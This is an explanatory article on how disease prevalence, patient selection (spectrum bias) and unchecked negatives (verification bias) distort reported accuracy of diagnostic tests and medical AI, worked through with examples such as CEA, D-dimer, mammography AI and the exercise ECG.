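# How datasets with too many abnormal cases distort AI evaluation and what models learn to report

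## Why a test's accuracy depends on who is tested

A diagnostic test sorts people into those who probably have a condition and those who probably do not. Researchers measure its accuracy by trying it on people whose true condition they know from a better procedure, such as a biopsy, and report the results as a few percentages. Those percentages depend on who was tested as well as on the test itself. A blood test that detects large tumours in hospital patients may miss small ones in people who feel well. Even when a test works equally well in both groups, a much larger share of its positive results will be false alarms where the disease is rare. Clinical epidemiologists have studied these effects since the 1970s.

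The problem has come back with medical AI. Developers train and test software that reads X-rays or answers medical questions on collections of cases, and in many of these collections disease is far more common, or far easier to see, than in a clinic. This can make the reported scores misleading and leave the software too likely to report disease, and both effects follow from simple arithmetic.

### The two-by-two table

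Take a group in which everyone has had both the test and the reference standard, meaning the procedure that the researchers treat as the truth about each case. Every person then falls into one of four cells. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, used a study of liver scans in 344 patients, with pathology as the reference standard:

| | Pathology abnormal | Pathology normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
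| Scan abnormal | 231 (true positives) | 32 (false positives) | 263 |
| Scan normal | 27 (false negatives) | 54 (true negatives) | 81 |
| Total | 258 | 86 | 344 |

The columns give two basic measures. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of truly abnormal cases that the test labels abnormal, here 231 of 258, or 0.895. Specificity is the share of truly normal cases that the test labels normal, here 54 of 86, or 0.628. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 0.372.

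The predictive values come from the rows. The positive predictive value (PPV, or precision) is the share of abnormal calls that are correct, here 231 of 263, or 0.88. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of normal calls that are correct, here 54 of 81, or 0.67.

A patient who has a test result needs the rows of the table, because sensitivity and specificity start from the true condition. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody knows the true condition at the time of the prediction. But each row mixes people from both columns, so its make-up depends on how many sick and how many healthy people the study happened to include. In the liver study, the prevalence, or base rate (the share of the group that truly has the condition), was 75%. Altman and Bland calculated that at a prevalence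 of 25%, the same scan would have a PPV of 0.45 and an NPV of 0.95.

The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For the liver scan it is 0.895 / 0.372, or 2.41, so an abnormal scan is 2.41 times as common among people with liver disease as among people without it.

### From the test to the patient

Suppose a test goes to N people, and write prev for the prevalence, sens for the sensitivity and spec for the specificity. There are N × prev sick people, of whom the test flags N × prev × sens. There are N × (1 − prev) healthy people, of whom it wrongly flags N × (1 − prev) × (1 − spec). Dividing the first group of flagged people by the second gives the odds that a positive result is right:

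post-test odds = [prev / (1 − prev)] × [sens / (1 − spec)]

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. The first bracket is the odds of disease before the test and the second is the likelihood ratio. For the liver scan the pre-test odds were 3 to 1, and 3 × 2.41 gives about 7.2 correct abnormal calls for every wrong one. To get a share instead of odds, divide the correctly flagged people by everyone flagged. N cancels, and what remains is the PPV:

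PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

This example applies a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9, to 1,000 people at each of three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | about 8% |

The test is the same in every line. At 1% prevalence it still catches nine of the ten sick people, but it also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones. People, including doctors, find this hard to believe. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which physicians gave a test's sensitivity when asked for its PPV. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

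Real gaps between test set and clinic can be just as wide. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a system that uses scans made without contrast dye to predict whether a brain tumour would light up if the patient had the dye. In the test set, 89.4% of patients had such a tumour, and the PPV (the share of positive predictions that were correct) was 0.968. The paper's supplement calculates that at 10% prevalence, with the same score threshold, sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would fall to 0.284. The NPV (the share of negative predictions that are correct) would rise from 0.510 to 0.988. A system that looks best at confirming enhancement in the test set might therefore be more useful for ruling it out in routine follow-up.

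### Which scores move with prevalence

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column of the table. Testing ten times as many healthy people of the same kind raises the counts in one column but doesn't change its proportions. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is stable for a similar reason. It is the chance that a random abnormal case gets a higher score than a random normal one, so it doesn't depend on how many cases are in each column.

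Measures that combine results from normal and abnormal cases change with prevalence. They include PPV, accuracy (the share of all calls that are correct), F1 (the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity), and the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity at every possible threshold. Researchers often estimate this area using average precision.

In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) built an example in which one classifier scores two groups of people. The first group has 100 sick and 100 healthy people, and the second has 100 sick and 1,900 healthy. The sick people's scores have the same distribution in both groups, and so do the healthy people's scores.

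| Measure | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Specificity | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| AUROC | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| PPV | 94.4% | 47.2% |
| F1 | 79.1% | 55.7% |
| Average precision | 0.918 | 0.463 |

The same counts also give the accuracy, which rises from 82% to 94.6% while the PPV halves. The 1,900 healthy people make up 95% of the total, so a program that called everybody healthy would be 95% accurate. Tests on six models in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) fit the same pattern. AUROC stayed flat apart from small fluctuations at extremely low prevalence, while F1 and related scores rose with prevalence.

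Researchers disagree about whether AUROC's stability is an advantage. Several argue that it makes a model look better than it is when disease is rare, and they recommend the precision-recall curve instead. Van Calster and colleagues reject this. They write that the area under the precision-recall curve is lower because it measures something different, and that it leaves out true negatives, which in medicine are people spared a needless procedure. Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, find AUROC less useful for UK screening programmes, which must decide at one threshold whether to recall each woman. They ask for sensitivity, specificity and predictive values at the prevalence found in UK screening. Their position is compatible with Van Calster's, because AUROC is a fair way to compare how well two models separate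 sick people from healthy ones, but a screening service can't use even a high AUROC to work out how many false alarms to expect.

### Why researchers enrich

The obvious way to account for prevalence is to test on ordinary patients in their ordinary proportions, but this requires a large sample. At a prevalence of 0.5%, finding 100 cancers takes about 20,000 people, and even 100 cancers give a fairly imprecise estimate of sensitivity. If a test detects 90 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 94%.

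Cancer is rare in breast screening. In the screening datasets that *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed, cancers found at screening made up 0.64% to 0.71% of cases, and at most 1.22% once researchers added cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes how a British team assembled a representative set of 26,000 women with 526 cancers, counting those diagnosed up to 39 months later. The team still added a second set containing only cancers to have enough of each type.

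This is why researchers use enriched datasets, in which abnormal cases are more common than they are where the system will be used. Enrichment reduces storage and computing costs, and when the test is expensive or invasive, it spares many healthy people from having it. In *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024) advise keeping the natural prevalence in data meant to check a system for real-world use. For training, they prefer equal numbers of normal and diseased cases, because otherwise a model needs a very large sample to learn well.

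### Enrichment that can be undone

How much harm enrichment does to a test set depends on how the researchers picked the cases. If they start with a complete group of patients, keep everyone with the disease, and randomly sample the rest at a known rate, they can recover the original figures. To do this, they weight each person by one divided by that person's probability of being picked.

Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, studied 1,295 patients whose family doctors suspected a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg. All had an ultrasound, the reference standard, and 289 had a clot. A blood test called D-dimer was abnormal in 271 of those 289 and in 621 of the 1,006 without a clot. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients with an abnormal result who had a clot, was therefore 271 / 892, or 0.30.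 The researchers then drew samples with one control, a patient without a clot, for each case. A typical sample had 289 cases and 289 controls, and 178 of the controls had an abnormal D-dimer. The PPV in that sample is 271 / 449, or 0.60, double the true figure. But only 289 of the 1,006 patients without a clot were sampled, a rate of 0.287, so each control represents about 3.48 patients. Weighting the controls accordingly raises the 178 false positives to about 620 and returns the PPV to 0.30.

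Reweighting also works for AI systems. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, compared a full year of Swedish screening, about 40,900 examinations, with an enriched set of 5,201. After reweighting, the AI systems' accuracy figures were statistically similar in the two sets. Sensitivity at any given threshold was bound to match, because both sets contained the same 867 cancer examinations. The comparison therefore showed that 4,334 randomly chosen healthy examinations could stand in for 40,022.

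Correcting a dataset sometimes takes more than two weights, one for people with the disease and one for people without it. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), a study paid for by the AI company Vara, used German data that over-represented both cancers and suspicious examinations that had gone to a consensus meeting. Too many suspicious-looking healthy breasts make specificity look too low, so the researchers weighted each type of examination to match its share in the screening programme.

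In studies that follow people over years, the weights may have to differ from person to person. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested a breast cancer risk model on enriched samples from a Dutch cohort. People with longer follow-up were more likely to be selected as controls. This distorted even the C-index, a measure related to AUROC for follow-up data, which was 0.61 in the unweighted samples but 0.65 both after weighting and in the full cohort. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was distorted much more. The unweighted samples had 18.38 times as many cancers as the model predicted, compared with 1.69 times in the full cohort and 1.68 times in the samples after weighting.

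### Selection that cannot be undone

For many other enriched sets, researchers collect patients with established disease from a specialist clinic and healthy people from elsewhere. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the usual outcome as "the sickest of the sick" set against the "healthiest of the healthy", with sensitivity and specificity both too high. *Biomarkers in Gastric Cancer* assessed 17 accuracy studies and found a high risk of bias from patient selection in eight, nearly all for this reason. In one study, the healthy group consisted of hospital staff at occupational health checks.

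Weighting cannot make up for kinds of cases that are missing from the dataset, such as early tumours among the sick or ulcers among the healthy, because a weight can only multiply cases that are there. Even careful studies can have such gaps. The German mammography data contained only cancers that screening had detected, so weighting them cannot show how the software does on cancers that the radiologists missed.

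Even with a realistic prevalence, the PPV formula gives the wrong answer if the test's sensitivity and specificity were measured in the wrong patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the hypothetical case of a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. The first published study compared ear, nose and throat patients with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. At 10% prevalence, that gives a PPV of 78%. The second study tested the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which gives a PPV of 50% at the same prevalence.

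Sick and healthy people in a test set can also differ in ways unrelated to severity. When Schurz and colleagues deliberately took images of cancers from one manufacturer's mammography machines and images of healthy women from another's, the AUROC rose or fell depending on which machine supplied which group. Screening experts therefore consider how a set was collected as well as its proportions. Chalkidou and colleagues recommend consecutive or random collection or, where disease is too rare for that, the design that Biesheuvel's team used. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, applied a cruder rule and excluded enriched sets with more than 10% cancers unless the researchers had reweighted the results. Because that rule considers only proportions, it can let through a badly chosen set.

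A single dataset can suffer from three distortions. The first is prevalence arithmetic, which shifts PPV and the other mixed measures even when the sick and the healthy look the same as they do in the clinic. The second is spectrum bias, an error in the estimated sensitivity or specificity that arises because the cases tested are easier, harder or otherwise different from those met in use. It can occur even when a dataset has not been enriched with abnormal cases. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined 18,707 consumer health queries from AI benchmarks and found that 5.5% concerned the management of chronic disease, which accounts for 39% of visits to doctors. The third is verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects whether anyone checks the case against the reference standard. Doctors send patients with positive results for a biopsy but not most of the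 others, a practice that Biesheuvel and colleagues call "good clinical practice but a bad starting point for diagnostic research". Most of the cases the test missed are therefore never counted, and sensitivity looks better than it is.

### What a learner takes from the data

All of this concerns measuring a finished test. An AI system is also trained on cases, and data in which disease is too common or too obvious may affect what it learns.

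Bayes' rule partly explains this dependence. A classifier trained to output probabilities learns to combine the evidence in an image with how common the disease was in the training set. Suppose an image's features are nine times as common in sick people as in healthy ones. If half the training cases were sick, a well-trained classifier will put the probability of disease at 90%. In a clinic with 1% prevalence, the correct probability is about 8%. A threshold that suited the training set will therefore cause a lot of overcalling (reporting abnormalities that are not there) in the clinic.

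AUROC would not change, because the classifier still ranks the images in the same order. Its score can therefore be accurate even when its probabilities are far too high. Conversely, a model with a sensible base rate may get an inflated score because it was tested only on obvious cases. An inflated score and a shifted tendency to report abnormalities therefore need separate evidence, and whether either can be corrected is a further question. If a classifier outputs a number, arithmetic can often correct for a known change in prevalence. It is less clear what to adjust in a system that writes its findings in sentences, or in a radiologist who has just read a hundred films, half of them showing a tumour.

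People may also pick up the tendency from the software. von Felten and colleagues had 46 lay participants judge whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from one model trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. The skewed model made it harder for participants to tell when to rely on the advice, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The study was small, used synthetic data and included no doctors, so it provides little evidence of how large such an effect would be in a hospital.

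## A cancer blood test tried on the very sick and the healthy

Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a protein that the fetal gut and many bowel tumours produce. Healthy adults have only traces of it in their blood. In 1969 researchers in Montreal published a way to measure it. They detected it in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, a sensitivity of 97%, and did not find it in healthy people or in patients with diseases outside the digestive system. Although the 36 patients were already known to have advanced cancer, these results raised hopes of diagnosing bowel cancer from a blood sample, or even screening for it, as Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett recount in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*.

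### What happened in other patients

Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic tried the Montreal assay on their own patients. LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*, published the results in 1972. Their first attempt, with 239 usable samples, detected only 65% of the bowel cancers. The team then modified the assay, obtained a stronger antibody and tested a second set of 154 cases. Detection improved, but false positives became more common too:

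| Patients in the second set | Positive for CEA | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer of the colon or rectum | 46 of 56 | 82% |
| Inflammation through the full bowel wall | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Chronic inflammation of the bowel lining | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Healthy people | 2 of 14 | 14% |

The specificity was 86% (12 of 14) in the healthy people but 26% (10 of 38) in the patients with inflamed bowels. The groups are small, but the test could hardly tell cancer from inflamed bowels, and a doctor would want it mainly for distinctions like that. The few patients with chronic lung disease, kidney failure or diabetes all tested positive. LeBel and colleagues pointed out that such illnesses are common at the same ages as cancer.

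Another group had found almost the opposite. Only one of its 41 patients with colitis tested positive, and surgeons found a cancer in that patient. LeBel's team thought the results probably differed because its own colitis patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of the other group's were outpatients. If so, the test's specificity depended on how sick the people without cancer were.

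Later work found a similar gap between healthy people and patients with benign bowel disease. Franchimont, Zangerle and colleagues (1974), in *Measurement of carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) in normal subjects*, detected CEA in 4.2% of 1,017 normal subjects. Kuusela, Jalanko and colleagues (1984), in *Comparison of CA 19-9 and carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) levels in the serum*, used 37 patients with benign bowel disease as their comparison group, and 30% of them tested positive. The two laboratories used different assays, which may explain part of the gap.

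LeBel's team found no link between a tumour's stage and the CEA level. *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer* summarises a later study of 358 surgical patients that found a steep one. The level was above the cut-off in 4% of patients with stage I cancer, 25% with stage II, 44% with stage III and 65% with stage IV. The test was therefore least sensitive in the patients whom screening could help most.

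*Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population* (Stevens, Mackay and Cullen, 1975) came closest to testing CEA as a screening tool. The study used blood that 956 residents of Busselton, Western Australia, all aged 60 or over, had given in 1969. Forty-four samples were positive. Over the next four years, records showed cancers of the kinds associated with CEA in 6 of those 44 people and in 18 of the 912 who had tested negative. Doctors had suspected three of the six cancers before 1969. Some of the other 18 tumours may not have existed when the residents gave blood, so 6 out of 24 is not a true sensitivity, but it is far below 35 out of 36.

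Doctors gave up on CEA for diagnosis and screening. *The Future of Tumor Markers* reports that only 30–50% of bowel cancer patients have raised levels, and describes the test's remaining use, watching for recurrence in people known to have had the disease. Because an assay with a fixed cut-off does not learn from the patients in a study, the choice of patients could distort CEA's reported accuracy but could not make the test more likely to give a positive result for a given blood sample.

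### Which patients belong in the study

In 1978 the American physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why so many diagnostic tests have excellent results at first and later prove worthless. Their two main examples were CEA and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, a blood test for bacterial infection. The two main problems they identified were that researchers chose too narrow a range of people with and without the disease, and that they often failed to keep the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis. The second problem matters because knowing the answer changes what people see. Jaeschke and colleagues give the example of doctors who notice a nodule on a chest X-ray only after a CT scan has revealed it.

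The first problem became known as spectrum bias, although Usher-Smith and colleagues note that Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use that term. Usher-Smith's team prefers "spectrum effect" because it is normal for a test to perform differently in different groups. The error comes from applying a figure measured in one group to another.

The argument applies to both halves of a study. The group with the disease should include small tumours as well as large ones, and patients with few symptoms as well as many. A doctor can use a negative result to rule out cancer only if the test also detects cancers that are hard to find. A study that includes only advanced cancers can't show that it does.

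The group without the disease should be mostly people who could be mistaken for having it. For bowel cancer, that means patients with colitis, diverticulitis or unexplained bleeding, and perhaps patients with cancers elsewhere. A doctor can use a positive result to rule cancer in only if patients with conditions that resemble it usually test negative. Healthy volunteers provide little information about this because nobody would have suspected them of having cancer. Jaeschke and colleagues write that "almost any test can distinguish the healthy from the severely affected."

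Researchers usually select extreme cases unintentionally. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* attributes this to case-control sampling, in which researchers recruit the sick and the healthy separately. They start with people whose status is already known, and those tend to be the clear-cut cases. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic, where the pregnant women are unmistakably pregnant and the others are mostly friends and relatives who almost certainly are not. This sample leaves out women who are a few days pregnant, who are the hardest to classify and the most likely to buy a test.

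The usual remedy is to recruit people before their diagnosis is known. Jaeschke and colleagues praise a study of lung scans for doing this. It enrolled patients whose doctors had a high, medium or low suspicion of a blood clot in the lung, and then established who had one.

### Changing the patients and leaving the test alone

A test's sensitivity is an average over the kinds of sick people in the study, and its specificity is an average over the kinds of people without the disease. With two kinds in each group:

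sensitivity = (share severe × detection rate in severe disease) + (share mild × detection rate in mild disease)

specificity = (share healthy × negative rate in healthy people) + (share look-alike × negative rate in look-alike conditions)

A hypothetical blood test detects 95% of severe cancers and 40% of mild ones. It is correctly negative in 97% of healthy people and 60% of people with a condition that resembles cancer. These four rates stay the same throughout the example.

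| Setting | Cancers: severe / mild | Others: healthy / look-alike | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published study | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 95% | 97% |
| Hospital clinic | 60% / 40% | 30% / 70% | 73% | 71% |
| Population screening | 20% / 80% | 95% / 5% | 51% | 95% |

Suppose 20% of the patients at the hospital clinic have cancer. A doctor who trusts the published figures will believe a positive result is right 89% of the time. But with the test's sensitivity and specificity in the clinic's patients, it is right 39% of the time.

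The same calculation can be done with real CEA detection rates, taken from the 358 surgical patients. In a group of bowel cancer patients with 10% at stage I, 20% at stage II, 30% at stage III and 40% at stage IV, these rates give an overall sensitivity of 45%. If the proportions are reversed, so that 40% are at stage I and 10% at stage IV, the sensitivity falls to 24%. Readers can do this calculation for their own patients only if a study reports results separately for each stage.

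### How large the effect is

In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues used 184 published accuracy studies to try to measure how much design flaws distort results. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, their main result was that case-control studies overestimated a test's performance threefold compared with studies that recruited a single cohort. Performance here means the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 / 0.25, or 16. Tripling that gives 48, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 87% each. A reader could easily miss an overestimate of this size in a single paper, but it would cut the test's apparent error rates from 20% to about 13%.

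Rutjes and colleagues followed in 2006 with an analysis of 31 meta-analyses. Studies that did not enrol patients consecutively overestimated accuracy by about 50% compared with those that did. Consecutive enrolment means taking every eligible patient who arrives, which stops researchers from skipping difficult cases. The radiology review gives the example of ultrasound for clots in the deep veins of the leg. In a study of consecutive patients, scans by emergency doctors had 70% sensitivity and 89% specificity. Other studies, with non-consecutive patients, reported 100% sensitivity and specificities of 92% to 100%.

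A weakness of these comparisons is that they involve different studies, and a case-control study may also be smaller than a cohort study or come earlier in a test's development. The threefold figure is an average for a type of design, so nobody can use it to correct an individual paper.

*Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) examined 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. In eight of the meta-analyses, prevalence had a statistically significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. Sensitivity followed no consistent pattern, but specificity tended to be 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of prevalence. If that relationship is linear, specificity would be 4 to 20 points lower in a clinic with 50% prevalence than in one with 10%.

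The largest analysis, *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023, Canadian Medical Association Journal), covered 6,909 accuracy studies from 552 meta-analyses in Cochrane reviews. It modelled sensitivity and specificity each against prevalence, comparing studies within the same meta-analysis. Higher prevalence was associated with higher sensitivity and lower specificity, and the result held across subgroups.

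### Why prevalence and spectrum move together

A test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when only the proportions of sick and healthy people change. But places where a disease is common usually have different kinds of sick and healthy people too, so both measures can differ there. Medical students often learn that prevalence affects only the predictive values. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a teaching article, describes sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", though it notes in brackets that they can vary with prevalence in practice.

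Family doctors refer patients they are worried about to a hospital clinic. Referral raises the prevalence of cancer and removes many of the mild cases and most of the plainly healthy people, but it lets through patients with other conditions that look like cancer. Cancers at the clinic are therefore easier to detect, but cancer is harder to rule out in the other patients. The clinic and screening rows of the invented example differ in this way, which matches the pattern that Murad and colleagues found.

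Usher-Smith and colleagues produced the same pattern in a simulation that involved no referral. They gave each person a true value of a continuous trait, such as blood glucose, and defined disease as a value of 7 or more. The test measured the trait with some error, so it mostly misclassified people whose true value was close to 7. The researchers then raised the population's average value, which increased prevalence from about 2% to about 50%. Sensitivity rose because a larger share of the sick were now well above 7, where a small error would not change their classification, while specificity fell because a larger share of the healthy were just below 7. Each varied by about 30 percentage points across the simulated range.

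In a second simulation, the population had two separate humps, as it might if researchers took patients from a hospital and controls from the community, so few people had values near the line. At 20% prevalence, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first simulation at the same prevalence. This explains why high prevalence goes with low specificity in a busy clinic but very often with high specificity in a case-control study. Both may have a high proportion of sick people, but the clinic's other patients are harder to tell apart from the sick ones than the study's controls are. The proportion of abnormal cases in a dataset therefore does not show which of the two it resembles.

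Spectrum may not fully explain Murad's result, because errors in the reference standard can create the same pattern. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 cases and a diagnostic model that made no mistakes. They scored it against labels from an imperfect language model that had read the radiology reports. If 10% of the cases have the disease, and the language model labels all 1,000 of them correctly but also marks 10% of the 9,000 healthy cases as diseased, the perfect model appears to miss 900 of 1,900 "sick" cases, and its measured sensitivity is 53%. At 90% prevalence, the same error rate mislabels only 100 cases, and measured sensitivity is 99%. If the language model instead misses 10% of true disease, measured specificity falls as prevalence rises, reaching 53% at 90% prevalence.

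Clinics may also set their thresholds differently. Where a disease is rare, false alarms add up quickly, so doctors have reason to require stronger evidence before calling a result positive. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. A correlation across thousands of published studies can't separate these causes, but it does show that a sensitivity measured in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another. Leeflang and colleagues advise doctors to look for studies with a prevalence close to their own, as a rough sign that the patients are similar too.

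### Studies of machine learning

Crowley, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) applied the same approach to AI in *Empirical assessment of bias in machine learning diagnostic test accuracy studies*. They extracted 281 two-by-two tables from 114 publications, located through 38 meta-analyses, and used regression to look for links between design features and reported accuracy. Their conclusion, that design features "may affect" estimates of accuracy, is much more tentative than Lijmer's. They also found that publications often omit important experimental details. This limits what such an analysis can detect, because nobody can compare two designs without knowing which studies used them. The cautious result is therefore not evidence that AI studies are immune to these effects.

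The CEA problem can recur in software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, warn that developers' own image collections may contain more obvious disease than would appear in a screening programme, or images taken under better conditions. People with chronic lung disease or scars from earlier tuberculosis can get high scores without having active disease. Older people and people with HIV may have forms of the disease that are harder to recognise. The World Health Organization recommends that programmes try the software on their own screening population and use the results to set the threshold.

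### When the choice of patients makes little difference

Some tests show little sign of spectrum bias. Xpert is an automated test that detects the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. In November 2026, Ye, Zhang and colleagues, in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, pooled nine studies of patients' tissue and pus samples and found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 100%. They then removed four studies that they classed as having separate control groups. In the remaining five, sensitivity was 80% and specificity 99%. If spectrum bias had inflated the test's accuracy, removing those studies should have lowered it, but it barely changed. *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests* reports that the sensitivity and specificity of rapid COVID tests also stayed about the same when the reviewers left out case-control studies.

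This may be because specificity is a weighted average across people without the disease, so changing their mix alters it only if the test performs differently among them. Inflamed bowels can release CEA, but a spine infected with some other bacterium doesn't contain tuberculosis DNA. If healthy people and people with look-alike conditions both test negative about 99% of the time, their proportions hardly affect specificity. Sensitivity depends more on which patients are tested, because the test more easily misses the disease in samples with few bacteria.

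The evidence from Xpert is limited, however. Only five studies were left, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, wide enough to hide a substantial effect. The comparison may also have been less clear-cut than it sounds, because two of the four excluded studies enrolled patients with suspected spinal tuberculosis, according to the review's own description. The choice of reference standard had a far larger effect. When Ye and colleagues pooled studies that used bacterial culture alone as the reference, specificity dropped to 62%. Culture misses many real spinal infections, so a correct positive from Xpert often counted as a false alarm.

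### What the checklists ask

The STARD checklist, for researchers writing up an accuracy study, covers the selection of cases. Its items include how the researchers identified and enrolled participants, how severe the disease was in those who had it, and what other diagnoses the rest had. The last two are the weights in the formulas for sensitivity and specificity, respectively. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for AI systems, adds items on where the data came from and how the researchers prepared and divided them. Both checklists govern only reporting, so a paper can include every item and still describe a badly chosen group.

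Reviewers use QUADAS-2 to judge other people's studies. In its first section, on patient selection, they check whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided a case-control design, and avoided inappropriate exclusions. They also judge whether the patients match the people doctors would use the test on. Twenty-seven systematic reviews of diagnostic AI published by the end of 2020 used QUADAS-2. Of the 423 studies in them, 243 had a high or unclear risk of bias from patient selection.

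These ratings depend on the reviewer's judgement. Ye and colleagues removed four studies from their main analysis for having separate control groups, but had rated only one of the four at high risk of bias from patient selection.

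## Heart and cancer tests whose negative results were never checked

A study can recruit the right patients and still report the wrong accuracy if only some of them undergo the reference standard test. This often happens with the exercise electrocardiogram (ECG), a test for narrowed coronary arteries. The patient walks on a treadmill while electrodes record the heart's electrical activity, and a drop in one segment of the trace suggests that part of the heart muscle is short of blood. The reference standard is coronary angiography, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the arteries, inject dye and take X-rays. Because angiography is invasive, most patients with a negative exercise ECG do not have it, while most with a positive one do. A dataset limited to patients who had both tests will therefore contain few negative exercise ECGs.

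In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein called the resulting error "work-up bias". Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983 and called it "verification bias", which is now the more common name.

### What the missing negatives do to the figures

In *Verification Bias*, Alonzo (2014) gives an example with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. The test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Doctors check all 170 patients who test positive but only 83 of the 830 who test negative.

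| | Positive, all checked | Negative, checked | Negative, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Healthy | 90 | 81 | 729 |

A researcher who uses only the checked patients gets a sensitivity of 80 / 82, or 98%, and a specificity of 81 / 171, or 47%. Sensitivity is too high because the calculation omits 18 of the 20 ill patients whom the test missed. Specificity is too low because it omits 729 correct negatives. The test therefore appears much better at detecting disease than at identifying healthy people, although its true specificity, 90%, is higher than its true sensitivity, 80%.

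The checked group is also an enriched dataset, though unintentionally. Its prevalence is 32% (82 of 253 patients), compared with 10% among all the patients.

The predictive values are correct even without the unchecked patients, because each is calculated among patients with the same test result. With or without them, the PPV is 80 / 170, or 47%, and the NPV is 98%. In the D-dimer study, Biesheuvel's team sampled patients by whether they had a clot, which distorted the PPV but left sensitivity and specificity intact. Here doctors select patients by test result, which distorts sensitivity and specificity instead.

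### The exercise test when everyone has an angiogram

*Changes in ventricular depolarisation vectors during exercise caused by regional myocardial ischaemia* cites Gianrossi and colleagues' meta-analysis of 147 reports that compared the exercise ECG with angiography. Across 24,074 patients, mean sensitivity was 68% and mean specificity was 77%, with wide variation between reports.

For *The electrocardiographic exercise test in a population with reduced workup bias* (1998), researchers at 12 American veterans' hospitals tried to avoid selective checking by enrolling 814 consecutive patients with angina who agreed to have both tests. The exercise test had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 85%. Half of these patients had coronary disease. At that prevalence, the older averages imply that 29% of people with a negative exercise test have the disease, while the new figures imply 39%. The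 study reduced the bias but did not remove it, because a quarter of the patients had been tested before.

Sensitivity was higher in another study with near-complete checking, the CE-MARC trial, where 580 of the 601 patients who did the exercise test had angiography. *Diagnostic and prognostic comparison of stress electrocardiogram, cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, published in 2025, reports a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 72.5%, close to Gianrossi's averages. Those figures count inconclusive tests as negative, and 44% of the tests were inconclusive. Excluding the inconclusive tests raised sensitivity substantially and lowered specificity. So part of the gap between the older reports and the veterans' study may come from differences in the patients or in what counted as a positive test.

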